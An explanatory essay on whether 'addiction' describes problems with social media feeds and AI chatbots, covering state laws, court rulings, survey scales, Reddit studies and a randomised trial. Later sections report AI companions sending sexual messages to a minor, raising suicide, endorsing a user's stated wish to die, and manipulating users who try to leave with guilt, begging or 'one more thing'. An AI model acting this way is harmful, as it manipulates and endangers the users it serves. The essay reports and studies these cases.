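In 2024, California and New York both passed laws that require companies to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed". California's SB 976 is titled the "Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act", and the "SAFE" in New York's SAFE for Kids Act stands for "Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation".

Neither law defines an addictive feed by what it does to people. The definitions cover feeds of users' posts that a platform selects or ranks using information about the person who is looking at them, such as what they have liked or watched. Both make exceptions, for instance for search results and for posts from accounts that the person has chosen to follow, provided that the platform doesn't use other personal information to rank them. Applied to a 15-year-old, the definitions give these results:

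| What she opens | Is it an "addictive feed"? |
|---|---|
| Videos chosen from her past likes, which she watches for five minutes a day | Yes |
| An endless list of posts from accounts she follows, newest first, which she scrolls until 3 a.m. | No |
| Results of a search for cello lessons | No |

So the laws apply the word to a feed that does this girl no harm but not to one that keeps her awake for most of a night. They could still be good laws, because personalised feeds may well keep more children up late than chronological ones, and a company knows in advance which kind it is running but can't easily tell which users are addicted. However, lawmakers could replace "addictive feed" with "personalised feed" throughout both laws without changing what companies have to do.

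*NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said feeds based on a user's previous likes or engagement are addictive when the state announced its detailed rules in July. The rules also bar notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m.

Courts have mostly let California's law stand so far. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued soon after it passed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of the law, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Google, TikTok and Meta then brought their own challenges, and in August 2026 federal judge Edward Davila rejected their requests to block the restrictions on recommendations (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). He saw a personalised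 feed for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests and not as the company's speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). A newspaper editor who puts a story on the front page is saying that it matters, but in Davila's view a company that shows a boy more football because he watched football is not saying anything. His reasoning did not depend on whether the feeds were addictive.

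The challenge to New York's law is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 NetChoice asked a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect on 25 January 2027, as *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports.

### Science, speech and company documents

Critics' first objection is that the science is unsettled. Neither diagnostic manual recognises social media addiction, and the best experiments on whether TikTok has effects like those of an addictive drug found little evidence that it does, though they could not rule it out. A jury that hears the word "addiction" for weeks may assume that doctors agree on more than they do.

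Supporters can reply that the cases don't depend on the diagnosis. If a carmaker's engineers report that a seat belt jams, the company has to fix it or warn drivers, whatever doctors call the injuries. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over how Meta designed its products, not as a publisher. On this view, the most important evidence is what Meta's researchers reported and what the company did next.

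This is a good answer on the duty to warn, but company documents only show what employees believed, and employees can be wrong. A Meta researcher who calls autoplay "addictive-like" may be using the word as loosely as anyone else. Someone still has to show that the design caused harm, and the New Mexico evidence on this point was open to dispute.

The critics' other main objection is about free speech. Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) that SB 976 violates teenagers' own rights by stopping them from receiving recommended posts from other users unless their parents agree. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, might never come across a supportive group the app would otherwise have recommended. She could still search for one, but only if she knew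 what to look for.

Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, sees a danger in states using public nuisance laws to get judges to redesign services that carry speech. Biedscheid left infinite scroll alone partly because he shared part of this concern. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, extends the concern to AI in *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. It argues that almost everything an AI system produces reflects some design decision, so if plaintiffs could avoid the usual protections for speech by pointing to "design", nearly any chatbot answer could lead to a lawsuit. R Street wants courts to separate claims about defective mechanisms from complaints that are really about what the AI said.

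Judges have not yet settled whether a feed is the platform's own speech. In 2024 another federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge". The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company. Davila, by contrast, found no First Amendment protection for personalised feeds because he did not treat them as the company's speech. Platforms lost both times, but the courts' reasons are hard to reconcile, and an appeals court may eventually have to choose between them.

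Some critics suspect that "addiction" is a cover for regulating content. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024) calls the title of SB 976 "moral panicky". The two statutes offer little support for this suspicion, because their definitions apply equally to football clips and posts about self-harm. Meta's settlement offers more support. The press and the states' lawyers described the case as being about addiction, but Meta promised to control posts on particular subjects. Meta agreed to this voluntarily, though, and many parents would welcome it.

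### What the word contributed

Very little has depended on the word. The Los Angeles jury did not have to find an addiction, Biedscheid said the label made no difference to his findings, and the two statutes would work the same way under another name. Lawyers don't need the word to sue over design, either. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 case that Biedscheid cites, the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that did not depend on anyone being addicted to Snapchat. It concerned a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behaviour.

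But "addiction" suits American law unusually well. The word leaves out harm from content, which is an advantage in court because Section 230 and the First Amendment make it hard to sue over content. A lawyer therefore has good reason to attribute a child's injury to endless scrolling, even if the posts the child saw did more of the damage. The word also helps plaintiffs answer the claim that users could simply have stopped. And when it appears in a company's own files, it can help prove that the company knew of a danger.

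If lawyers and lawmakers concentrate on harms they can call addiction, they may neglect others that are just as serious. Nesi described adolescents whose feeds were full of posts about suicide. Some of them might have a stronger legal claim if they had also been unable to stop scrolling, but the posts would be just as dangerous to those who could stop. The New Mexico case avoided this problem by treating sexual exploitation as a harm in its own right.

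The word may also have helped attract plaintiffs, press coverage and votes for the two laws. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can rerun the Los Angeles trial with "badly designed" in place of "addictive".

The word's accuracy could matter more in the next round of cases. New York has passed a separate law that requires warning labels about addictive features on social media. NetChoice is challenging it under the First Amendment, according to *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label law* (Mion, 2026). American courts are more willing to let a government compel a warning when it is factual and uncontroversial. If New York's label tells users that a feed is addictive, a judge may have to decide whether that is an established fact.

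## Is anyone addicted to AI chatbots?

Some people are probably addicted to AI chatbots, but nobody knows how many. ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so researchers have had much less time to study chatbots than games or social media. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, points out that neither DSM-5-TR nor ICD-11 recognises any disorder of chatbot use. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and from Reddit posts in which people describe their own use, and researchers disagree about how much either can show.

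### The "AIholic" critique

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. Billieux had criticised this way of finding new addictions ten years earlier, in the article on overpathologising everyday life. He and his co-authors argued that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on ChatGPT and other chatbots had not provided it. They worried that a premature label would lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of tools with many benefits.

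Vasiliu has since described at least seven scales, several of them adapted from older questionnaires. Zhou and Zhang adapted theirs from a scale for addiction to WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and Hu and colleagues adapted theirs from the Bergen scale. Vasiliu warns that adapting scales this way can become circular, because the questions are already modelled on an addiction. Satchell and colleagues deliberately built the same flaw into their questionnaire about friends.

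### A contented daily user

The items themselves show why critics are worried. In *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, researchers measured dependence with nine items from a longer scale by Wu and colleagues. Suppose a student uses a chatbot every day to plan her essays and check her reasoning. Her grades are good, she sleeps well and sees her friends, and she has no wish to cut down. She might answer like this:

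| Item (paraphrased) | Her answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Academic tasks are difficult without AI | Agree | She would be slower and is out of practice |
| Relies on AI to organise thoughts or to write | Agree | This is what she uses it for |
| Uncomfortable when AI tools are unavailable | Agree | An outage the night before a deadline is annoying |
| Prefers AI explanations to working things out alone | Agree | They are quicker than the textbook |
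| Less confident without confirmation from AI | Agree | She likes to have her work checked |
| Own critical thinking seems weaker | Disagree | She has not noticed any change |
| Difficult to reduce use | Disagree | She has never tried |
| Anxious or stressed when doing tasks without AI | Disagree | She still sits exams calmly |
| Uses AI more than intended | Disagree | She stops when the essay is done |

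*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* reports that answers on the full scale run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). If the nine items use the same range, and she gives a 4 where she agrees and a 2 where she disagrees, she scores 28 out of 45, just above the midpoint of 27. Another student could get the same score by agreeing with the last four items and the one about confidence. He may need help, though she doesn't, because he can't cut down, uses AI more than he means to, and feels anxious without it.

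This is partly a problem of people reporting a high total on the scale as a case of addiction. The researchers who chose these nine items describe them as a measure of reliance on AI for academic work, not of addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, which uses a different, eight-item scale, states that this scale has no clinical cut-off and treats the score as a matter of degree.

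But a contented user may still come to harm. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. The student in the example can stop whenever she likes, but she might be learning less than she thinks, and she would have no reason to complain until an exam.

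Some of the scale studies do report harm of the kind the critics asked for. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote 20 items for Chinese students and grouped them under uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. They then compared the scores of 892 students with other measures of how the students were doing. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

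| Part of the scale | Difficulties with friends | Depression | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | .55 | .25 | .06 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | .64 | .41 | −.11 |
| Mood modification | .60 | .27 | .05 |
| Negative impact | .78 | .54 | −.15 |

The correlation of .78 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the negative impact items already include questions about conflict with other people. The correlation of .55 for uncontrollability is harder to dismiss. Yet students who scored high on uncontrollability were no less satisfied with their lives, and the well-being questions included one about their relationships. One possible explanation is that some students tend to agree with whatever they read. They would score high on both the dependence and difficulties questionnaires, because each presented a series of negative statements to agree or disagree with.

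"Uncontrollability" may also be the wrong name for what Chen and colleagues measured. The part of their questionnaire with that name combines salience with tolerance and covers frequent use. In an earlier sample of 687 students, the average score on this part was 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 6, above the midpoint of 3.5. It seems unlikely that the average student had lost control, and many of them probably just used chatbots a lot.

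### What people describe on Reddit

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the word in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers. They collected 794 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot addiction from 14 communities, posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. Three coders read them. At first the coders disagreed most about posts that discussed chatbot addiction in general, so they kept only people's accounts of their own addictive use. This left 334 entries and raised the coders' agreement from .69 to .78, where 1 is perfect.

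Shen and colleagues sorted these into three types:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries): people become absorbed in stories and characters they create with a chatbot, often preferring them to their own lives. Some had already struggled with excessive daydreaming.
- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86 entries): people become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, a relative or a lover. Loneliness was a common factor.
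- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13 entries): people ask question after question, often telling themselves that this is productive, while their work or health suffers.

They recorded no type for the other 110. Sexual content came up in 23 entries, but they did not treat it as a separate type because it was not strongly associated with any one pattern of use.

They explain all three by the "AI Genie" of the title, meaning that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. A user only has to type, and a chatbot will play any character and continue a story for as long as she likes. By contrast, a television series ends, and a friend sometimes wants to talk about something else.

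Some of the accounts are far more serious than the contented student's. One person kept deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app, felt chest pain when doing anything else, and found relief from stress only in chatting. Another spent whole days on roleplay, and their schoolwork suffered. A third had withdrawn from society for years and cried over the replies because the chatbot was kinder than people had been. If the first account is accurate, it describes much of what a clinician would look for in an addiction.

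It is less clear how many of the 334 were like this. Shen and colleagues found at least one symptom in 197 of them and report their percentages out of those 197. The last column below gives the percentages out of all 334.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 with a symptom | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% | 19% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% | 13% |
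| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |

Conflict is the item closest to functional impairment, and about four in five of the people who described addictive use did not mention it. They may have had such problems and left them out, since they were posting on Reddit, not answering a clinician's questions.

Tolerance is missing from the table. Shen and colleagues did not observe it in the usual sense of needing more and more time. They suggest that people instead use chatbots more broadly, opening more conversations or bringing more kinds of problem. That is possible, but the contented student's use might broaden too. Griffiths's model requires all six components, so the absence of tolerance would rule out an addiction. The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder do not include tolerance, so they may be a fairer test. Some of these people seem to meet them, although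 few posts could show that the pattern had lasted a year.

Shen and colleagues answer the critics by offering these accounts as examples of the harm that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues could not find. They argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. In the University of British Columbia press release *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, senior author Dongwook Yoon complains that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue". The release also acknowledges that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

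The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks nobody is harmed. A few hundred people's stories are enough to show that some users feel they have lost control, and that some are failing at school or neglecting their friends. The stories are much weaker evidence that "addiction" is the right name. The researchers searched for posts about addiction, so they mostly found people who had already chosen the word, and they coded symptoms largely under Griffiths's headings. Their search was less likely to find posts that described the same trouble as loneliness or insomnia. Anderson and Wood's experiment is another reason for caution, because Instagram users who had just thought of their use as an addiction recalled more failed attempts to cut down.

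The three types may be more useful to people who want to stop than the general label. Shen and colleagues found 79 entries in which people rated something they had tried. Breaking the habit, for example by deleting the app, had helped in 13 of 28 cases. People with the escapist type did better with a substitute, such as writing stories or roleplaying with other people, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Making real connections helped all four people with the companion type who tried it, but none of the three with the escapist type. It makes sense that someone who misses inventing stories would need something different from someone who misses being loved, but the numbers are tiny, and people who have recovered may be more eager to post about it.

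### Soulmates, coaches and teenagers

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether signs of addiction vary with the role a chatbot plays. The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 interactions between a person and a chatbot. They grouped the chatbots into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach and guardian, and inferred signs of addiction from the harms people described.

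Romantic partners were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although people also credited these roles with practical benefits such as personal growth. This is surprising if you expect romance to be the greatest danger. The pattern may partly reflect what people write about. Someone who uses a chatbot as a coach probably has a goal, such as passing an exam, and will notice and mention it when they fall behind.

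The percentages are shares of posts, so they do not mean that a quarter of people with an AI coach have had their lives disrupted. Agarwal and colleagues also included posts from r/CharacterAI, the largest community, only if they were above a certain popularity. This may favour dramatic stories or jokes over ordinary posts.

Some of these signs are better evidence of addiction than others. Agarwal and colleagues replaced Griffiths's "tolerance" with "attachment to chatbot", but a man can be very attached to his dog without needing more and more time with it. Mood modification is also a weak sign, since Bediou and colleagues found that it typically doesn't distinguish keen gamers from addicted ones. Life disruption is much closer to what clinicians mean by impairment, so the result for coaches and guardians deserves more attention than the one for lovers.

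*Romance, Relief, and Regret* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts in which users who gave their ages as 13 to 17 discussed Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented or famous characters. According to Shen and colleagues, the teenagers mostly started for emotional support or to be creative, and some became too attached. The study reported salience, conflict, relapse, withdrawal and mood modification, the same five components that Shen and colleagues found in their own, mostly broader, set of communities. It has the same limits as their study, and nobody can check the users' ages.

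Neither of the teenagers' reasons for starting is unhealthy in itself, but the reason may affect what happens later. Vasiliu describes a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or for company accounted for the link, while using it for fun or to get things done did not. A parent might therefore learn more by asking a daughter why she talks to a chatbot than by counting the hours she spends on it.

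### A four-week trial

Surveys and posts can't easily show how chatbots affect people, because people choose how to use them. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 981 people used a version of ChatGPT for four weeks and sent it more than 300,000 messages in all. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

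The trial measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of AI, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. Participants reported all four themselves. For problematic use, they filled in the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, one of the seven scales that Vasiliu describes, so the critics' doubts about such scales also apply to the trial.

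In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage shrank among heavy users. Fang and colleagues' October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of either the kind of chatbot or the kind of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in, as did those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it socially. Vasiliu's review of May 2026 still repeats the earlier result that voice may ease loneliness at first.

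People arguing about addiction are most likely to cite the trial's association between heavy use and loneliness, but the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The study of Chinese adolescents makes this more plausible, because the distress came first in that study. Heavy use may also make people lonelier, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

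Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show whether having one makes people more dependent than going without. The trial was not designed to detect addiction either. Four weeks is a short time for a lasting pattern to develop, and chatting for five minutes a day because you were told to is very different from spending a year with an AI boyfriend. In a better test, researchers would offer a companion to half of a group of people who want one, ask the other half to wait, and follow both for many months. They could then ask whether those with the companion had tried and failed to cut down, and how they were doing at work or school.

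There is little evidence so far on how strongly people want to use chatbots. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, a study of undergraduates, cites research in Bogotá in which young adults valued using AI tools more than money under some conditions. This is a little like the experiments in which people worked for time on TikTok. But someone might have sensible reasons to turn down a small payment in order to finish an essay with ChatGPT. The Bogotá result shows that people find the tools rewarding, which researchers could have learned by asking them.

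### Three problems under one name

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the same words for different problems. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that a study's questions often did not measure what it claimed to study. They list a 2024 study that defined dependence as over-reliance and a 2025 study by the same lead author that defined it as compulsive use. At least four studies did not define their main term.

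They therefore ignored the labels and sorted the evidence by what researchers had measured. The last column gives an invented example of each problem.

| What the study measured | What it tended to go with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism, low self-esteem | A man deletes a roleplay app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday |
| Cognitive over-reliance | Academic stress, trust in AI, weaker skills | A student can no longer plan an essay without a chatbot |
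| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the chatbot as warm or human | A widow takes every worry to a chatbot and has stopped phoning her sister |

Only the man's problem resembles what clinicians call addiction. The student may feel no craving and would happily give up the chatbot if somebody else planned her essays. She needs practice, and a teacher could help her more than an addiction clinic. The widow may not want to stop, and she may easily limit herself to half an hour a day. The important question for her is whether the chatbot comforts her or gradually replaces her sister. If a newspaper reports that all three are "addicted to AI", readers will probably picture someone like the man.

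The three can also occur together. Dagnino and colleagues describe them as distinct in theory but often connected in practice, and the widow might well find that she can't stop. They also don't exactly match Shen and colleagues' three types, which are all supposed to be forms of addiction. Someone in an epistemic rabbit hole can't stop asking questions, which is compulsive use even if he could answer most of them himself.

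Some writers knowingly blur these distinctions. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) say they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependence, rather than in line with formal diagnostic criteria. They then discuss emotional bonds, lost critical thinking and compulsive use as parts of one problem, though they acknowledge that relying on ChatGPT for company does not in itself lead to addiction. Readers who miss the definition could easily take the paper as evidence for a clinical condition.

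Vasiliu tries to rank the terms by severity, from problematic use to dependence to addiction. But he defines problematic use as involving impairment or distress, and says that dependence need not involve clear impairment. By these definitions, a contented person who relies heavily on a chatbot is dependent but doesn't meet the definition of problematic use, which is supposed to be less severe. It seems better to treat dependence as a separate question than as a step towards addiction.

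The review by Dagnino and colleagues maps the research but does not grade the quality of the studies, nearly all of which were surveys. Twenty of the 37 studies used college or university students, and 17 came from China. Students have more reason than most people to rely on AI for thinking and writing, so these studies are probably better evidence about over-reliance than about companions. The link between compulsive use and depression could also run in either direction.

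### How common is it, and does it last?

Vasiliu reports two prevalence estimates. In the study of Chinese adolescents, 17% were dependent on AI at the first survey and 24% a semester later. Among 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns of use. Both estimates come from questionnaires, so neither is a rate of addiction in the strict sense. The Chinese researchers adapted their questionnaire from one about smartphones. The increase in China may reflect how quickly pupils took up AI over those months. The second survey also had about 1,200 fewer participants than the first, so the two groups are not quite the same.

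Shen and colleagues chose Reddit because cases are relatively rare and a forum is a good place to find them. But Reddit can't provide a better estimate of how common these problems are, because nobody knows how many users had similar problems and never posted, or had no problems at all.

It is also unclear how long these problems last. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary that compares AI companies to drug cartels, calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". It gives no evidence for this, and could hardly have had any, because chatbots had been widely available for less than three years. It also says it is far too early to add chatbot addiction to the diagnostic manuals. More cautiously, it advises clinicians to ask patients with new or worsening symptoms about their chatbot use.

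Vasiliu describes a patient who did not fit the gloomy prediction. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had used ChatGPT to create five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two characters who behaved like caring sisters, and to leave out romance. He improved over the next ten days without giving up chatbots, though one patient with such a short follow-up proves little. A doctor who thought of his trouble only as an addiction might have insisted that he stop completely.

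Vasiliu puts the number of chatbot users at more than 987 million, so if even one in a thousand had lost control of their use and come to serious harm, that would be almost a million people. To find the real rate, researchers would have to interview a random sample of users about control and impairment, then interview them again a year later to see who had recovered.

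## Which harms of AI companions does "addiction" leave out?

Even a perfect count of people who had lost control of their chatbot use would miss many people whom chatbots have harmed. It would leave out a girl who receives sexual messages on her first evening with a companion, and a man who chats with one for ten minutes a day and grieves when the company shuts it down.

Long use directly causes some harms, such as lost sleep. For others, such as grief, it is a condition rather than the cause, because the harm requires a shared history. Long use is irrelevant when a single exchange would have been enough to cause the harm.

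### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised her allegations in an order on whether the case could go ahead. Judges assume a plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, and no court has tested hers since.

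Much of Garcia's account does sound like addiction. According to the order, Sewell "became addicted" within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone, left the basketball team and did worse at school. Garcia also alleged that he lost sleep, was often late for school, and tried to use the app on other devices after his parents took his phone away.

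Other allegations concern what the characters said to him, not how long he spent on the app. Characters exchanged sexual messages with him. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. Garcia also alleged that the character kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it. A boy who had used the app for one evening could have received any of these messages, though they would probably have meant less to him.

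The idea of addiction may even have led the adults around Sewell to overlook the chatbot. His therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media for his problems. According to the lawsuit, the therapist talked to his parents about dopamine and social media addiction and recommended that he spend less time on social media. If someone had asked whom he was talking to, and about what, they might have found out about the chatbot.

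In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described the harm partly in the language of addiction, speaking of children's "emotional dependence" and of products designed to "hook our children". She also described chatbots that constantly mirror and validate a child's emotions.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and no way for users to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects. Garcia's lawyers could therefore connect what the chatbot said to the app's design without proving an addiction.

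The case never went to trial. Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The plaintiffs dropped the suit on 15 October "with prejudice", which means that they cannot bring it again, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases that cites court dockets. The docket does not give the settlement's terms. Character.AI also declared bankruptcy in October and is looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). As of late October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

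### Harm in a few messages

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what companions say rather than how long people use them. It draws on 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika, which 10,149 users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and developed a list of 13 harmful behaviours in six categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then coded the rest. In all, 10,371 excerpts (29%) contained harmful behaviour.

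| Category | Example (paraphrased) | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Carrying on with a sexual scene after the user says stop | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Changing the subject when a user says her daughter was bullied | 25.9% |
| False information | Calling the French Open a golf tournament | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Telling the user that they are a failure | 9.4% |
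| Substance abuse and self-harm | Offering cannabis on an imaginary date | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | Claiming to have used a hidden camera in someone's house | 4.1% |

None of the 13 behaviours depends on how much someone uses Replika. The two closest to addiction are control, such as urging a user to leave work early to spend more time with Replika, and manipulation, such as making a user feel guilty. Together they account for just under 10% of the harmful excerpts.

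This does not show that overuse is a minor problem, because Zhang and colleagues classified the chatbot's behaviour. A user who chatted politely with Replika for 14 hours a day would not appear in the table. People also tend to post screenshots of unusual conversations, and some were testing Replika by handing it imaginary weapons. The 29% may be too high even for this collection, because the human coders found harm in only 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23%. Replika's underlying models have also changed since 2023.

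The researchers put 304 excerpts (2.9%) under self-harm and suicide. In one, Replika asked how the user might treat themselves the next day. The user answered that they would die, and Replika replied as if this were a pleasant plan. Long use may affect how likely such a reply is, but it can happen without long use, and a single one could be dangerous for someone already in crisis.

Sexual misconduct was the most common kind of harassment and violence, at 16.3% of all the harmful excerpts. It included both unwanted advances towards adults and sexual conversations with minors, so the figure does not measure how many children were involved. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a news investigation which found that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Here too, the time a child spent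 chatting is irrelevant to whether the messages were wrong, just as it would be if an adult had sent them.

### When the user says goodbye

Some AI companions pressure people who try to leave. This is a manipulative engagement technique, a specific act by a chatbot to prolong a relationship. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so an app that responds manipulatively to goodbyes will mostly affect its most engaged users.

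They then tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Replika's rate was 31% and Character.AI's was 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, sent no manipulative replies.

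The audit cannot show why the chatbots replied like this. A company may have trained them to keep people talking, or the chatbots may have learned clinginess from romantic fiction. Users also write many of the characters on these apps, and Knox and colleagues mention one on Character.AI called "possessive boyfriend". Someone who chooses that character presumably expects some possessiveness. But Flourish shows that a companion does not have to behave this way.

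De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether the tactics work. Each participant chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages the participant then sent | Seconds the participant stayed |
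|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Is surprised that the user is leaving already | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user has not answered it | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |

The last tactic produced almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, an increase that the paper describes as "up to 14x". People stayed about 80 seconds longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led some people to argue with the pushier replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying only to be polite.

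In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't require long use. But both groups had only just met Jessie, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that tactics based on guilt might work better in a long relationship.

Asking whether users are addicted would miss most of this, since addiction doesn't develop in 80 seconds. Allcott and colleagues' definition of an addictive feature fits better, because many people would choose in advance not to have a companion that begs them to stay. But they might not object to every tactic. In a final experiment, begging and grabbing made people more inclined to abandon the app, but "one more thing" did not, even though it had kept people longest. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies could easily overlook its most effective one.

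Character.AI has also made an emotional appeal to people trying to delete their accounts, warning them that they would lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. The warning was a fixed notice in the app, so the company can't attribute its wording to a chatbot.

### Losing a companion, or being unable to leave one

In early 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay from the app, and users reported reactions like grief. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company did this after an outcry over unwanted sexual advances, some of them towards minors. It restored the feature for some users a month later. The removal protected some people from unwanted advances but hurt others who had done nothing wrong.

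Users reacted similarly in 2025 when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's main interface. Knox and colleagues note that some users who complained were mourning the model. Character.AI's bankruptcy could cause many more people a similar loss if a buyer changes the characters or closes the service.

A questionnaire might record grief over a lost companion as withdrawal, because the person is upset at being unable to use a chatbot. One way to tell the two apart is to offer a different chatbot. Someone who craves conversation with a chatbot may be content with it, whereas someone who is grieving wants the lost companion back. Grief requires a shared history with the companion but not heavy use, just as people mourn friends they saw only once a month.

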